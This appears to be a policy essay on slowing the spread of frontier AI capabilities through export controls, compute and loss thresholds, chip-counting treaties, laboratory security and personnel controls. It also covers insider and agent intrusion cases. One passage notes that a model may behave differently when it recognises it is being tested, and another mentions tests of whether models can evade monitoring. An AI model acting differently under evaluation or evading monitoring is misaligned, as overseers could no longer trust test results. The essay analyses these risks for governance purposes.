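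Chatham House's complaint about inconsistency is harder to answer. Allies and suppliers had to plan around a worldwide licensing system that the next administration dropped, a ban that it reversed within months, and looser rules on sales to China followed by tighter limits on third countries. Buyers had a reason to stockpile whenever controls were announced early or seemed likely to change.

### Do controls help Huawei?

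Nvidia head Jensen Huang warned in September 2025 that US curbs and Beijing's policies would together help China's chip industry grow. Energy Daily quotes him as saying that Chinese chipmakers were "nanoseconds behind us." On this view, selling American chips to China keeps its developers dependent on Nvidia's software and denies Huawei the customers it needs to improve.

Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but each ban does give Chinese buyers a reason to accept a worse chip from a supplier that Washington can't cut off. CSIS describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from its whole supply chain. It also notes that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reached a more advanced generation in 2022 than experts had thought possible with older tools.

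There are two good replies. First, Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, having set up its national chip fund in 2014. Second, American sales can't weaken Huawei's hold on the market if China refuses to buy the chips. After Washington allowed the H20 again, Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks believed China was rejecting the H200 too.

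Huawei's main problem is also supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output provides about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's. The gap reflects how few advanced chips Huawei can make, and more orders won't change that without better chipmaking tools and more memory. RAND calculates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, with higher energy use and harder engineering. Controls on tools and memory therefore limit the switch to Huawei's chips more than controls on finished chips encourage it.

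That judgement assumes that export controls on chipmaking tools keep working. CSIS cites reports that Huawei is testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and aims for volume production by 2027. If it succeeds, China could expand its output of advanced chips without ASML's machines, and restrictions on Nvidia's sales would do little except reserve the Chinese market for Huawei.

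## Do compute thresholds still catch the most capable models?

Export controls restrict a rival's access to chips, while compute thresholds determine which models carry legal duties, mostly for domestic developers. Frontier models trained with little compute weaken the case for export controls, but they are a bigger problem for thresholds, because a model below the threshold can escape the duties entirely.

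### What the thresholds do in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

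California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Any developer of such a "frontier model" must publish a report when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's main purpose as gathering evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and public bodies checking their claims. That evidence therefore omits models below the threshold. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with similar provisions.

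Lawmakers chose compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Compute also rises with training cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler describe these advantages in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

### How efficiency moves a fixed line

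If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, it drops from one threshold to a lower one in ln(ratio of the thresholds) / ln(f) years. Going from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP takes about 15 months at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, and about 25 months at a threefold rate.

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of the very few models thought to exceed it. If training efficiency has tripled each year for three years, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need about 4 × 10^23 now. If efficiency has grown sixfold each year, it would need under 5 × 10^22, which 100 H100 chips could supply in about two and a half weeks at 30% of their peak speed.

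Efficiency gains can let models trained below the threshold match older models trained above it, but not necessarily the newest ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), separate two effects of these gains. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, get more from the compute it already has. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and both become ten times more efficient. The follower now has the leader's old capability, while the leader has reached a level that would previously have taken 10^27. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually find dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

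In this example, a threshold set between the two compute budgets catches the leader in each period. It fails if it is meant to control a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because the follower gains that ability without crossing the threshold.

The argument depends on leaders using their efficiency gains to build better models at the same or greater scale. A leader can instead use the gains to train an equally capable model with less compute. If its methods are private, regulators who watch compute won't see that it has become more efficient.

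### What falls below the lines now

Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is the clearest sign that leaders do this, though Anthropic may not have been the first. The table compares Epoch AI's training compute estimates for several other models with both thresholds.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over California's 10^26? |
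|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Depends on the model | No |

If these estimates are right, the 10^26 line that California adopted a month after GPT-5's release would have missed GPT-5 but caught the weaker Grok 4. The EU's lower line similarly catches GPT-4 but misses the far more capable Kimi K2.5. However, Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the 10^26 line would have caught GPT-5 if its true training compute were just over 1.5 times the estimate.

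California's law still applies to Anthropic if any of its models was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which may well be true of its largest ones. A single such model makes a company a frontier developer. But the duties to publish a report and disclose incidents cover only frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. A strong Claude model below it is therefore exempt, and the public has to rely on what Anthropic chooses to publish. The EU is better placed to catch such models, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

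SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The disclosure gives the department an obvious reason to recommend a lower threshold, but that threshold would become outdated in the same way. At sixfold gains a year, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only 15 months of progress.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 line

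Anthropic had already circulated a draft federal bill to members of Congress that used the lower threshold, treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. The company presumably knew by then that a 10^26 FLOP threshold would miss much of its own model range.

The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A rough cost estimate supports part of his complaint. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9 million hours on an H100 at 30% of peak speed, or less than $20 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more companies will be able to each year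 as chips get cheaper. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP would exclude these companies, but it would also miss models at the frontier. Once leaders can do with tens of millions of dollars what their rivals do with hundreds of millions, no single compute threshold can separate them from start-ups.

Safety advocates had a different complaint, that the bill made it too hard to block a release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government would have to find an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety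 backlash*). Both complaints can be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and still give the government too little power over them.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) goes further and rejects the premise that danger rises with the compute used to train large language models. It argues that an adversary can build a weapon-relevant system for one task from specialised data, efficient methods and ordinary hardware. It also argues that without an agreed definition of what makes AI a weapon, governments can easily renegotiate compute thresholds when their economic priorities change. The first objection is right about narrow systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one. The objection is less damaging to a rule meant to find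 the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic's disclosure is a more serious problem for that kind of rule.

### Watching companies instead of models

One way to cover leaders whose training runs fall below a compute threshold is to regulate the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest a trigger based on spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. A leader can't avoid this trigger by training one model more cheaply. The trigger also counts spending on experiments and synthetic data, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and are largely left out of a threshold on one model's training. If a lead comes from private methods, most of the compute used to find them is in that 90%.

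However, a spending threshold misses companies that build capable models with less money. The figures Denain and Wu collected imply that MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $100 million and $250 million on research compute, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. A $1 billion threshold would probably exclude both, even though such companies release models only months behind the frontier and let anyone download them. That may be acceptable in a law aimed at dangers that first appear in frontier models, but not in one aimed at dangers that grow as capable models become widely available.

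Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose tracking all of a company's compute. The company would log every job, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their illustration, a company without limits puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research, and a company that has agreed to slow down puts in 20%. Regulators would not have to estimate how efficient any training run is, but they would need a good definition of capabilities research, and Dean and Larsen concede that many cases are unclear. They also think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, though further checks might limit the error to about 6%.

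### Capability tests

Tests measure what a model can do, which training compute only approximates. A model that can find serious software flaws is dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, and whether the skill came from secret methods or from training on a rival model's outputs.

One problem with relying on tests is that results come only once there is a model to test, when its developer may already be using it internally. Results also depend on which tests are chosen, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to grow (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

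Regulators could still use compute and spending to decide which developers must submit to tests, then use the results to decide which duties apply. This is close to what Heim and Koessler had in mind. If most developers above the threshold only had to run some tests, its exact level would matter less and a low threshold would be less burdensome.

### Limits on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes another measure. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would cross each limit only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

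Log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in a text the model hasn't seen, where the probability is what the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on test data from OpenAI's own code. GPT-4o was at about 0.90. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Getting from GPT-4o's loss to 0.70 would take nine years at the old pace and about 15 months at the new one.

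Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a threshold because it reflects efficiency gains in pretraining, whether public or secret. A developer that reaches the loss limit with a tenth of the usual compute is still caught. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered loss "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

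But loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, though a change of tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) may distort the comparison, as the blog also notes. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

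Kaplan replied on 4 December with a similar objection. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his main example, that a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876, before the more capable o3, with a loss of about 0.90. Regulators can infer from a low loss that a model is at least fairly capable, but they can't rule this out when the loss is high. Kaplan also warns that a limit could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He would combine a general capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

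Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, though this problem is probably easier to fix. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second then seems to be almost at Pachocki's limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared test set removes the difference.

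Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could make such a test set fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. For example, a model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but may still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the developer's code and data.

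Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a loss limit, developers would keep discovering better methods without using them to make larger advances. These unused secret methods would pile up, and anyone who stole them, or any company that broke the agreement, could advance very quickly. They still favour the limit because a delay is useful even if progress is faster afterwards, and they would add restrictions on research into such methods.

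### Treaties that count chips

International agreements rely on compute even more than domestic laws do, because a government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its laboratories' code but might let them count chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes the most ambitious such agreement, called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 rather than race to build it. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

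Publishing every method seems reckless unless something else limits cheating. According to backslashN's summary of the reasoning, open algorithms are safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. In the lead formula, Plan A sets private efficiency to 1 for everyone and relies entirely on the ratio of monitored projects' compute to hidden projects' compute.

That protection weakens as training requires less compute. Suppose inspectors can find any cluster that does more than 10^25 FLOP a year, which is about 1,100 H100s at 30% of peak speed. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, a hidden project can't train one within a year until efficiency has improved a hundredfold. That takes 31 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 50 months if it improves threefold. If the model takes only 10^26 FLOP, these times are halved. Efficiency might improve more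 slowly under a treaty that restricts experiments, but Barnett's catalogue suggests that many good ideas can be discovered with little compute.

Openness would also help the hidden project by letting it copy the best published recipe and skip most of the experiments that take up a leader's research compute. A commenter on backslashN's post concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause can't last as long.

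Vladimir Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. In his example, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and methods available since then make training about three times more efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Matching Fable 5.2 would take more, and the next generation might need around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These figures are guesses based on prices and published loss curves.

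Even if Nesov is right, 10^26 FLOP is not much compute to hide. Ten thousand H100s could supply it in a little over a year on about 14 megawatts, and SemiAnalysis thinks about a hundred times that many chips have already reached China despite export controls. If efficiency improves sixfold over the next year, fewer than 2,000 chips would then be enough. A hidden project would need more chips to run many copies of its model. That need may be the better safeguard if the danger comes from large numbers of AI researchers working at once, but it offers little protection if a few copies can do the damage.

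Verification also requires more than counting chips, because a registered data centre can run forbidden work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research requires audits of what the chips are doing. The tools for these audits are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down, relying on inspectors and satellites, and developing better tools before switching the data centres back on.

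## If leads rest on secrets, what would laboratories have to protect?

Export controls, compute thresholds and treaties that count chips all act on hardware. If the leaders are ahead partly because of what they know, that knowledge also needs guarding, mostly by the companies that have it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting laboratories' methods in a June 2024 memo. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the memo gave the clearest rationale for keeping advanced AI within a small group of US allies.

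Aschenbrenner estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Companies used to publish most of their methods, so everyone benefited. Once the leading laboratories stopped publishing, their private gains would accumulate until they were worth 10 or 100 times as much compute. He expected the breakthroughs of the next few years to matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. By comparison, he guessed that US chip controls raised Chinese developers' compute costs about threefold. He also thought that developers would run short of text to train on. Whoever solved that problem, perhaps through reinforcement learning or synthetic data, would have an advantage that rivals couldn't make up for with more chips.

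He wanted companies to protect methods years before they needed the same protection for weights. A thief who took GPT-4's weights would soon have an outdated model, but the laboratories were already developing the methods for much stronger ones. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, because thousands of people knew the most important secrets and the laboratories barely vetted them. Weights would become critical later, especially the weights of a model that could do AI research, because a thief could use it to find new methods.

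### How the argument has held up

Aschenbrenner was right about where the next gains would come from. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model three months after the memo, and in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs below 10^26 FLOP. Some companies with plenty of chips also trail, as he would expect. xAI did with Grok 4, though a single poor training run could also explain that case.

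The gap with China fits his numbers less well. In the lead formula, methods worth 10 times the compute give a lead of 11 months if g is 12, or 7 months if g is 50. Methods worth 100 times the compute double that lead, and any advantage in chips adds to it. Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind on unfamiliar tasks in late 2026. Even an eight-month lead requires only 5 times the effective compute if g is 12, or 14 times if g is 50, and chips probably account for much of that.

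Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked, as he warned they would. That makes his forecast hard to refute, since he expected a long lead with good security and a short one without it. Reasoning models are the best test case because they were the kind of breakthrough he had in mind. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model 130 days before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs, but stricter staff vetting and better locks at OpenAI wouldn't have prevented that.

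His figures are also right only if secrets last a long time. If efficiency triples every year and every gain starts out private, a leader has to keep about two years of gains secret to get a tenfold advantage, and about four years for a hundredfold one. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, a tenfold advantage would take one year of secret gains and a hundredfold one would take two. I think he was right that methods deserve protection but overestimated how long they would stay private.

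The case for protecting methods before weights has also weakened. It made sense when a stolen model was of little use, but a thief with the weights of Claude Mythos Preview could have bypassed Anthropic's limits on access.

### Why ideas are harder to confine than weights

Model weights are easier to protect from theft because they take up so much space. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 2.8 terabytes if each weight is stored in one byte. If the data centre's outgoing connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying the model out takes almost 11 months. Sending a 1,000-word description of how the developer trained it would take less than a tenth of a second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, but such limits don't protect ideas.

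RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that companies generally can't isolate algorithmic insights in one digital file. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A company can keep model weights on a few machines and let staff use them through a narrow interface, but it can't restrict an idea that way when a research team needs to discuss it every day.

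But only part of a training recipe can be stated in a sentence. The central idea of reasoning training is to reward the model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and a competitor who knows it still has most of the work to do. The exact data mixture, the training code and the record of hundreds of failed experiments fill many files, which a company can restrict access to. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more had to know the basic idea.

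He pointed to quantitative trading firms as proof that companies can keep such secrets, even though people in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. The comparison is useful for leaks through gossip and job changes, but trading firms, unlike AI laboratories, don't sell millions of people access to what their secrets produce.

| How an idea gets out | What it can carry | Measures that help | What they miss |
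|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whatever the company releases | Review before release | Ideas already in print |
| Conversation | The central idea, and what didn't work | Telling fewer people; secrecy agreements | Private talk |
| Intrusion | Code, experiment logs, messages | Isolated networks, monitoring, checks on suppliers | Unknown flaws, often in other companies' software |
| Insiders | Anything they can see, plus tacit skill | Vetting, access logs, physical security | What people remember when they leave |
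| Inference from the product | That a method works, and sometimes how | Hiding the model's reasoning; limiting access | The fact that it works |

Rivals can infer some of what a laboratory knows through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of the laboratory's model. This passes on the model's skills more than the methods used to build it. Secrets could also be stolen from data centres abroad. The Carnegie Endowment notes that physical access would make it easier for a host state to steal training data and algorithmic insights as well as weights.

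### Security levels for weights and for ideas

Companies have had a common way to measure the security of model weights since 2024, when Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in a RAND report. Each level describes the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

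| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The burden on research grows quickly at the higher security levels. The lower levels mostly require what any well-run technology company should do anyway. SL3 means taking access away from people who used to have it. For protection against states, Aschenbrenner listed data centres cut off from outside networks, cleared staff working in secure rooms, and a second person's approval before anyone runs code. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a May 2026 attempt to turn the top level into concrete requirements, calls for standards that are "productivity-optimised", so its drafters take the loss of speed seriously.

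Reliable prices for each level are hard to find, but the cost of delay gives a sense of scale. Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as an example. Wasting a tenth of its 2024 research compute would have cost OpenAI about $500 million, before any spending on guards or new buildings.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says the laboratories' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers only a personal estimate. The standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 roughly matches SL3. It was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company.

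RAND published the first comparable scale for ideas in July 2026. Its report identifies 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights, in nine categories, and defines five "insight security levels" against the same range of attackers. A company can use the framework to judge its protection, but RAND does not prescribe which level to reach. RAND also considers insights far harder to contain than weights. A company could therefore be at the third level for its weights and lower for its methods, and two incidents in autumn 2026 suggest how that might happen.

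### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had shown Alfozan near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also describes a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

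Prosecutors charged him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he pleaded not guilty in November. The two sides have argued about a foreign connection mostly in hearings on whether to release him. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). They also argued that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked the tickets. The defence answered that the official is a relative of his wife and that she left because of a visa problem.

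On 24 November the judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). According to the defence, prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to treat the investigation as finished (凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026)). The trial is due to begin in January.

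OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, where the Justice Department says executives regularly discussed proprietary research and product plans (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). OpenAI dates the installation to around 28 September, so the recorder was probably in place for about two days. Its contents were encrypted, and nobody has shown that anyone outside the company heard them. Whatever the court decides about Alfozan, a recorder in that room could have captured a secret without anyone accessing a system that holds weights.

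### The intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defences under the company's own programme for outside researchers. In October 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had gained access within 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents went through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration rather than breaking into Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, the material they reached included meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about advanced models.

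Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It denied that Cathedral had reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' tools, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic closed the access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

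Cathedral considers the test a wake-up call for American business, while Anthropic thinks Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to the minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for *The Washington Post*, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

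Anthropic's defences worked by the standard for protecting weights, but the result is less comforting by a standard for protecting ideas, because meeting transcripts and staff messages are where methods get discussed. It is not known whether these particular messages contained anything a rival could use. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a US official who reasoned that if such a young company could get in, China might not be far behind. The official was guessing, but a spy service that did get in would have no reason to report it, so the public record contains mainly failed attempts and authorised tests.

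### Is it worth guarding ideas that rivals will rediscover?

Many methods don't stay exclusive even if nobody steals them. Outsiders soon came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that many discoveries take little compute. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some opponents of strict controls think US companies may have no durable advantage over foreign competitors. If they are right, secrecy slows American research and protects very little.

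The lead formula gives a rough idea of what secrecy buys. Suppose that all efficiency gains start out private and that rivals have each one after T months. The leader's methods are then always T months ahead, and this gives a lead of:

**Lead from secrets = T × ln(yearly efficiency gain) / ln(g)**

Each month of secrecy adds 0.44 months to the lead if efficiency gains are threefold and g is 12, or 0.59 months if gains are tenfold and g is 50. Security that kept methods private for eight months instead of four would therefore add about two months to the lead. The true figure is lower because developers still publish some of their methods.

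Suppose this security slows the leader's algorithmic progress by a tenth. If rivals keep making their own discoveries at the same pace, the slowdown shortens the lead by 0.5 to 0.7 months each year and cancels the benefit of the security after a little over three years. If rivals mostly wait for the leader's methods to leak, they slow down too, and the leader keeps most of the benefit. The value of security therefore depends on how much rivals copy and how much they discover themselves, and the evidence suggests that Chinese developers do a good deal of both.

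Two extra months of lead may still be worth having. Aschenbrenner answered the objection by arguing that a lead of a year or two leaves time to make a dangerous system safe, while a lead of a month or two forces everyone to rush. Better security alone is unlikely to turn a lead of months into one of years, but smaller gains matter too. AISI puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months behind Claude Mythos 5 in hacking. Defenders who can use Mythos 5 therefore have about five months to fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable model, and two more months would help them noticeably.

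Security helps most when it protects information that is hard to rediscover. Once OpenAI showed that reasoning training worked, rivals knew what to look for, and tighter security could not have prevented that. But a rival without a laboratory's experiment logs and data recipes has to repeat the experiments, and Chinese developers have fewer chips for doing so. A laboratory with a limited security budget should therefore probably protect those files before it tries to stop researchers from discussing general ideas.

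A company that slows its work by tightening security alone falls behind its American competitors, even if the country would gain from every company doing the same. Aschenbrenner took this as a reason for all the laboratories to tighten security together. He also doubted that private companies could ever stop a determined state from stealing their secrets without the government's help, including its power to vet staff and threaten leakers with prison.

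## Should governments control who works on frontier AI and what they may share abroad?

Researchers who change jobs take the methods they remember with them, and securing a laboratory's files cannot prevent that. Companies can ask staff to keep methods secret, but only governments can refuse visas, grant security clearances or imprison people who steal secrets. The United States has long used these powers in weapons research but has used them sparingly in frontier AI. China has recently added its own controls.

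### Vetting, clearances and visas

Vetting means checking a person's finances, contacts and foreign ties before giving them access to secrets. The most thorough version is a US security clearance, which only citizens can hold, with rare exceptions.

Vetting keeps out people with known links to a foreign intelligence service but is much worse at catching someone whose loyalties or interests change later. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer in the best-known AI theft case, joined the company in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, when a young Chinese company was courting him. A check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, but repeated checks might have found something.

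Citizenship is also a crude test. The Carnegie Endowment cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. US prosecutors later charged two former employees, one of whom was an American citizen.

Visa limits take effect earlier, by keeping people out of US laboratories. In 2020 the United States barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 it put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, a visa that many foreign engineers use. The fee did not depend on the risk an applicant posed. Neither measure affects researchers who already have permanent residence, and anyone turned away can work for a rival instead.

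### Deemed exports and Americans abroad

Under US export law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a deemed export. So a chip company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can read certain designs. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or to published information.

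The rule covers almost nothing in frontier AI because it applies only to technology on the control list. The list includes chipmaking technology but has no entry for the recipes behind language models, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing removed the classification for model weights. Adding recipes would be difficult because officials would have to define methods they have never seen and update the definitions every few months.

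The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models applied similar logic to customers. A laboratory can identify its foreign employees more easily than its foreign customers, but to restrict them it would have to divide research teams that share code and meet throughout the day.

The US government can also restrict the work Americans do abroad. It has limited their work for Chinese chip factories since 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment lists similar limits for AI among the options for those who want tight control. Such a rule would stop an American from joining a laboratory in Shenzhen, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese researcher who gives up US residence and goes home, which is the case that worries officials most.

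### Contracts and lawsuits

Employers can also restrict their staff through contracts, but these restrictions are weak in California, where much of the industry works. The state refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid someone from leaving for a competitor. Confidentiality agreements remain valid there and let a company sue over a copied document, but researchers still take their skills with them when they leave. These agreements can also silence staff who want to warn outsiders.

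The earlier formula for secrecy suggests that a 12-month non-compete would add five to seven months to a lead if departing staff were the only way methods spread. The actual gain would be much smaller because rivals also learn from products and papers. Non-competes mostly keep people from moving between American companies, so they protect one company's lead more than the country's.

Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI show how US courts distinguish trade secret theft from ordinary hiring. xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI, and sued OpenAI itself a month later. By September, Li faced a restraining order and a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again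 in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that, in her view, asking new hires about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft.

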